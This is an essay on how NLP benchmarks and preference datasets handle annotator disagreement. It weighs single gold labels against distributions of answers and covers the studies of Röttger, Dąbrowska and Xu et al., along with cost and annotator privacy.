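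Basile and colleagues wrote partly in response to these two papers. They object that removing disagreement loses information and is unnecessary, because researchers can already score models against it. The second objection was optimistic in 2021, since their main example of a measure was cross-entropy, which the organisers of the LeWiDi competition later dropped. Basile and colleagues are also closer to Bowman and Dahl than they suggest, since Bowman and Dahl themselves list predicting the distribution as a remedy.

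Discarding hard items does little harm if annotators label them at random, and some evidence suggests that they sometimes do. In earlier work on metaphor, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's annotators withdrew some of their labels when they looked again four to eight weeks later. But the annotators who explained their inference labels to Weber-Genzel and colleagues stood by nearly nine in ten of them, so some disputed items have more than one answer that people will defend. Without those items, a test can't show whether a model consistently favours one kind of reader.

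Beigman Klebanov and Beigman consider the hard items useful for developing theories, and would add them to the test once a better theory settles their labels. That makes sense for a part of speech or the sense of "president", but it is harder to imagine a theory that would settle whether a tweet is funny. For most datasets, a reasonable compromise is to report accuracy on the items annotators agree on and, for the rest, a separate score based on the distribution of answers.

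### Applying a rule

A social media company that has banned threats of violence needs a program that finds threats, even if some annotators think the ban is too strict. It can write down one standard and have annotators apply it whether or not they agree with it. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, the team asks annotators what they believe, as in a survey. Neither is better in general, but a dataset made for one purpose is poorly suited to the other.

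Röttger and colleagues tested the difference with 60 annotators in three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
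| Control | Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The descriptive group's 73.9% agreement is only slightly better than chance, since a kappa of 0.20 implies that chance alone would have produced about 67%. The control group did no better, even though its members had a definition and a question that asked about criteria instead of feelings. The detailed guidelines were therefore what raised agreement. The control group also disagreed about mostly the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people rely on their own views when the instructions allow it.

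This strongly supports using a single reference when the purpose is to enforce a policy. The old measurement equation fits the task because each post has a true value, its status under the policy, and an annotator who departs from it has made an error.

However, high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can share a misreading. Guidelines also can't cover every case. Röttger and colleagues note that even detailed legal definitions of hate speech leave some room for interpretation, and that instructions can reduce racial bias in labelling but not remove it.

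Prescriptive annotation moves disagreement from the labels to the guidelines, which fewer people help to decide. Written guidelines make the choice of policy visible, so outsiders can criticise it, whereas no one in particular chooses the outcome of a majority vote. But Röttger and colleagues warn that guideline writers may ignore minority views if marginalised groups have no part in the process.

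According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied to an item. The paper proposes publishing the guideline with each label, a simple addition that would make such labels easier to check. If two annotators disagree about a post, a reader could then tell whether they applied different guidelines or interpreted the same one differently.

Röttger and colleagues mainly criticize datasets that follow neither approach. Some of the best-known gold standards have this problem, including SimLex-999 and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Their instructions asked for people's own judgments, which is descriptive, but researchers have since scored models as if the average ratings were a standard.

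### A shared convention

Words and grammar work only because people use them in roughly the same way. Someone who called a table a "chair" would be misunderstood, and nobody would think that perspective worth preserving. On this view, a language is what its speakers have in common, and averaging is a sensible way to find it.

The linguist Noam Chomsky wrote in 1986 that variation "can safely be ignored across a broad range of linguistic investigation". He wanted to explain how any child can acquire a language. Children hear different sentences, yet they seem to end up with the same grammar and to agree about sentences they have never heard. Many linguists have taken this as evidence that children are born with a bias towards certain grammars. Linguists making this argument are trying to explain what speakers share, so the differences between speakers are a distraction.

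William Labov, who did much to found modern sociolinguistics, focused on variation but located it in groups. In his view, "the individual does not exist as a unit of linguistic analysis". Speakers may alternate between "working" and "workin'", but they learn from their community how often to use each form and in which situations. Gregory Guy tested this in 1980 with the final "t" and "d" sounds that speakers in Philadelphia and New York often drop. Most individual departures from the community's pattern looked like statistical noise.

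Labov's view supports averaging over individuals, but it doesn't support a single label. If people in a town say "workin'" 40% of the time, that rate and the circumstances that raise or lower it describe the community. A majority vote would record only "working", so the appropriate reference for such a community is a distribution.

Communities also differ in how uniform they are. In Bristol, where the traditional "r" sound in words such as "north" and "near" is disappearing, speakers differ in how often they pronounce it and in which vowels and positions make it more likely. The average pattern therefore describes some speakers poorly.

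A more direct challenge comes from Dąbrowska (2012), in *Different speakers, different grammars*, which reviews experiments on grammar that linguists had assumed all adult native speakers know. In one, people heard a sentence and chose which of two pictures matched it. For "Every bowl has a fish in it", one picture might show three bowls with a fish in each plus a fish without a bowl, and the other the same three bowls plus an empty one. Guessing would be right half the time. The participants were 19 postgraduates and 31 people with at most 11 years of schooling:

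| Type of sentence | Postgraduates | Less schooling |
|---|---|---|
| The boy kissed the girl | 100% | 97% |
| The girl was kissed by the boy | 100% | 88% |
| Every fish is in a bowl | 100% | 78% |
| Every bowl has a fish in it | 100% | 43% |

The second group's low scores are unlikely to reflect poor concentration or the strangeness of the task, because they scored almost perfectly on the simplest sentences. A follow-up with adults on a basic skills course also makes this explanation unlikely. Seventeen low scorers received a short explanation and some practice, either on passives such as "The girl was kissed by the boy" or on sentences with "every". Both groups improved greatly, but only on the type of sentence they had practised, and the improvement lasted at least twelve weeks. More attention or a better memory should have helped with both types.

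Dąbrowska also answers the common argument that people must share a grammar because they understand one another. Many people communicate very well in a second language without having the same grammar as native speakers. Context usually helps, since a listener who hears that a man was bitten by a dog doesn't need grammar to work out who bit whom.

These results refute the claim that adult native speakers all end up with the same grammar, but they don't show that every test needs more than one reference. The picture task has an answer key. Several participants in the training studies said they had been guessing before the training, and a guess is not an alternative reading of "every". A researcher who wants to know whether a model understands such sentences should keep the one correct answer, but should not compare the model with a single "human level", because that would be 100% for these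 postgraduates and 43% for the other group. Even the 43% is an average of individual scores that ranged from 0 to 100% on the "every" sentences.

An experiment on Polish is closer to a case with no correct answer. Masculine nouns take either "-a" or "-u" in the genitive, the form used in phrases like "there is no...". The choice follows several loose tendencies with many exceptions. Dąbrowska gave 26 adults made-up nouns for unfamiliar objects and substances and asked them to supply the ending. Two of them consistently used "-a" for objects and "-u" for substances, one of the more reliable tendencies among real nouns.

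The other 24 chose "-a" 31% of the time on average, close to its frequency among real nouns for inanimate things. Polish speakers don't seem to pick the endings at random in those proportions, though, because about half of the participants used "-a" for fewer than 20% of the nouns, while a few used it for nearly all of them. A model that used "-a" 31% of the time would match the group average but behave like very few of the participants. The sample is small, and each person took part only once, so the experiment can't show how long these preferences last.

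In their 2018 review, *Individual differences in language acquisition and processing*, Kidd, Donnelly and Christiansen find significant variation among speakers of every age and argue that theories of how people learn and process language should account for it. If they are right, averaging removes evidence that linguists need, even when the average is accurate.

### Mistakes and prejudices

A soft label records all of the annotators' responses, including their slips. Suppose 92% of annotators give the obvious answer to an easy question and 8% press the wrong key. A model that is certain of the obvious answer has a Manhattan distance of 0.16 from the annotators, while a model that imitates their slips has a distance of zero. That scoring suits a simulation of annotators but not a program that people rely on for answers. Groot and colleagues saw a related problem when Mistral became worse at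 factual questions after they trained it on everybody's continuations of a text.

Prejudice is harder to handle, because people may hold it consistently and defend it. Bowman and Dahl give the example of word vectors in which typically Black female names such as "Keisha" are less similar to "lawyer" or "doctor" than typically white male names such as "Scott". If people's answers contain the same association, a model can score higher by reproducing it.

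This is a good reason not to value closeness to human answers for its own sake, but it applies to single references too. Averaging preserves a prejudice that most annotators share, because in the rating equation it is part of the item effect, a(i). Averaging cancels only the prejudices that shift ratings in different directions. A majority vote can also override the few annotators who recognise an insult, while individual labels would at least preserve their objections.

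Bowman and Dahl would instead test for specific biases separately and report the results next to the main score. They admit that this hasn't worked well so far. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, requires researchers to test for gender bias before they can see their other results, but most papers leave the bias score out. Someone must also decide which biases to test for. An American team might not think of caste, for example, although caste discrimination occurs in the United States as well as in India.

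In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) defend variation on moral grounds. Their subject is preference data, which consists of annotators' judgments about which of a language model's replies are better. Developers use these judgments to train the model to give the preferred kind of reply. Researchers who keep disagreement because it improves a model's performance could drop it whenever it stopped helping. Xu and colleagues want them to keep it anyway, as an end in itself ("Selbstzweck" in German), because it records the different values people hold.

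Zhang and colleagues studied two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the items, and plain error explained fewer than a quarter of the disagreements. In one case, two annotators preferred different replies to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One reply said no, and the other called it an open question. In another case, annotators disagreed over whether a list of blue cocktails should have a chatty introduction. If developers reduce such judgments to a single preferred reply, the model learns to be as decisive where people are divided as where they agree.

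The argument is persuasive for these examples, since neither annotator has made a mistake and neither preference harms anyone. It is weaker for an annotator who prefers the more insulting of two jokes about immigrants. Xu and colleagues exclude careless errors from the variation they want to protect, though they admit that errors are hard to identify. A sincere prejudice isn't a careless error, so this exclusion doesn't cover it. They also suggest measuring minority regret, which is how much worse off a minority is with the shared model than with one built for its own preferences. This measure would give the same weight to a group that wants more slurs as to a group that wants fewer.

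Much of what Xu and colleagues propose concerns recording opinions, which is a separate decision from acting on them. They want developers to choose annotators as carefully as survey researchers choose respondents, and to publish each person's answers. They also accept that some situations call for one decision. A court has to issue a single binding ruling, but judges who disagree can record their reasons for later courts to use. Similarly, a team could publish the label it chose alongside the individual answers it overrode.

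### Money and privacy

Bowman and Dahl estimate that a dataset of 500,000 inference items with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. At 45 seconds per label and $15 an hour, the labels alone would take 62,500 hours and cost about $940,000. Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture of people's beliefs about a single item takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. They cite a toxicity study that used 641 annotators but could cover only 15 posts. Xu and colleagues concede that preserving variation costs more, but argue that it's worth it.

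Most of the million dollars pays for the 500,000 items, which a team would need only to detect very small differences between very good models. A study of individual differences can be far smaller. Separating error from lasting differences among 40 people would take 16,000 labels, which would cost $3,000 at Bowman and Dahl's rates. A team could therefore build a large test with one answer per item and use a fraction of the budget to add a small test with many answers from each person.

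Privacy is a harder problem, because the features that make individual data useful also make people identifiable. Replacing names with codes helps, but Chen and colleagues could nearly always tell which of their four annotators had written a set of labels with explanations. Finding one person among millions would be much harder, but an annotator who has also posted reviews or comments under their own name has left writing that can be compared. The labels themselves may also reveal what someone thinks about religion, immigration or sex.

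Demographic details add to the risk. Five age bands, three genders, six ethnic groups and five levels of education make 450 combinations. In a dataset with 500 annotators, many would be the only person with their combination, and a colleague who knew that such an annotator had taken part could look up all of that person's answers.

Researchers can reduce this risk without losing much. Demographic details add little once a model has a person's earlier answers, so a team that wants to predict individuals could publish coded answers and keep the demographics private. The team would still need the demographics to check whether its annotators represent the intended population. Whether to publish free-text explanations is a harder choice, because they help researchers separate mistakes from considered readings but also contain the most personal style.

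### Which reference for which task?

| Purpose of the test | Suitable reference |
|---|---|
| Answering a question that evidence or an agreed definition can settle | One verified answer per item, with unsettled items scored separately |
| Enforcing a written policy | One label per item, with the guideline that justifies it |
| Finding out what a writer meant | The writer's own answer, where available |
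| Estimating how a population reads or uses language | The distribution of answers from a sample of that population |
| Predicting one person's judgments or language | That person's own answers or texts, with some questions repeated |
| Making one decision for people who disagree | The chosen answer, published with the individual answers |
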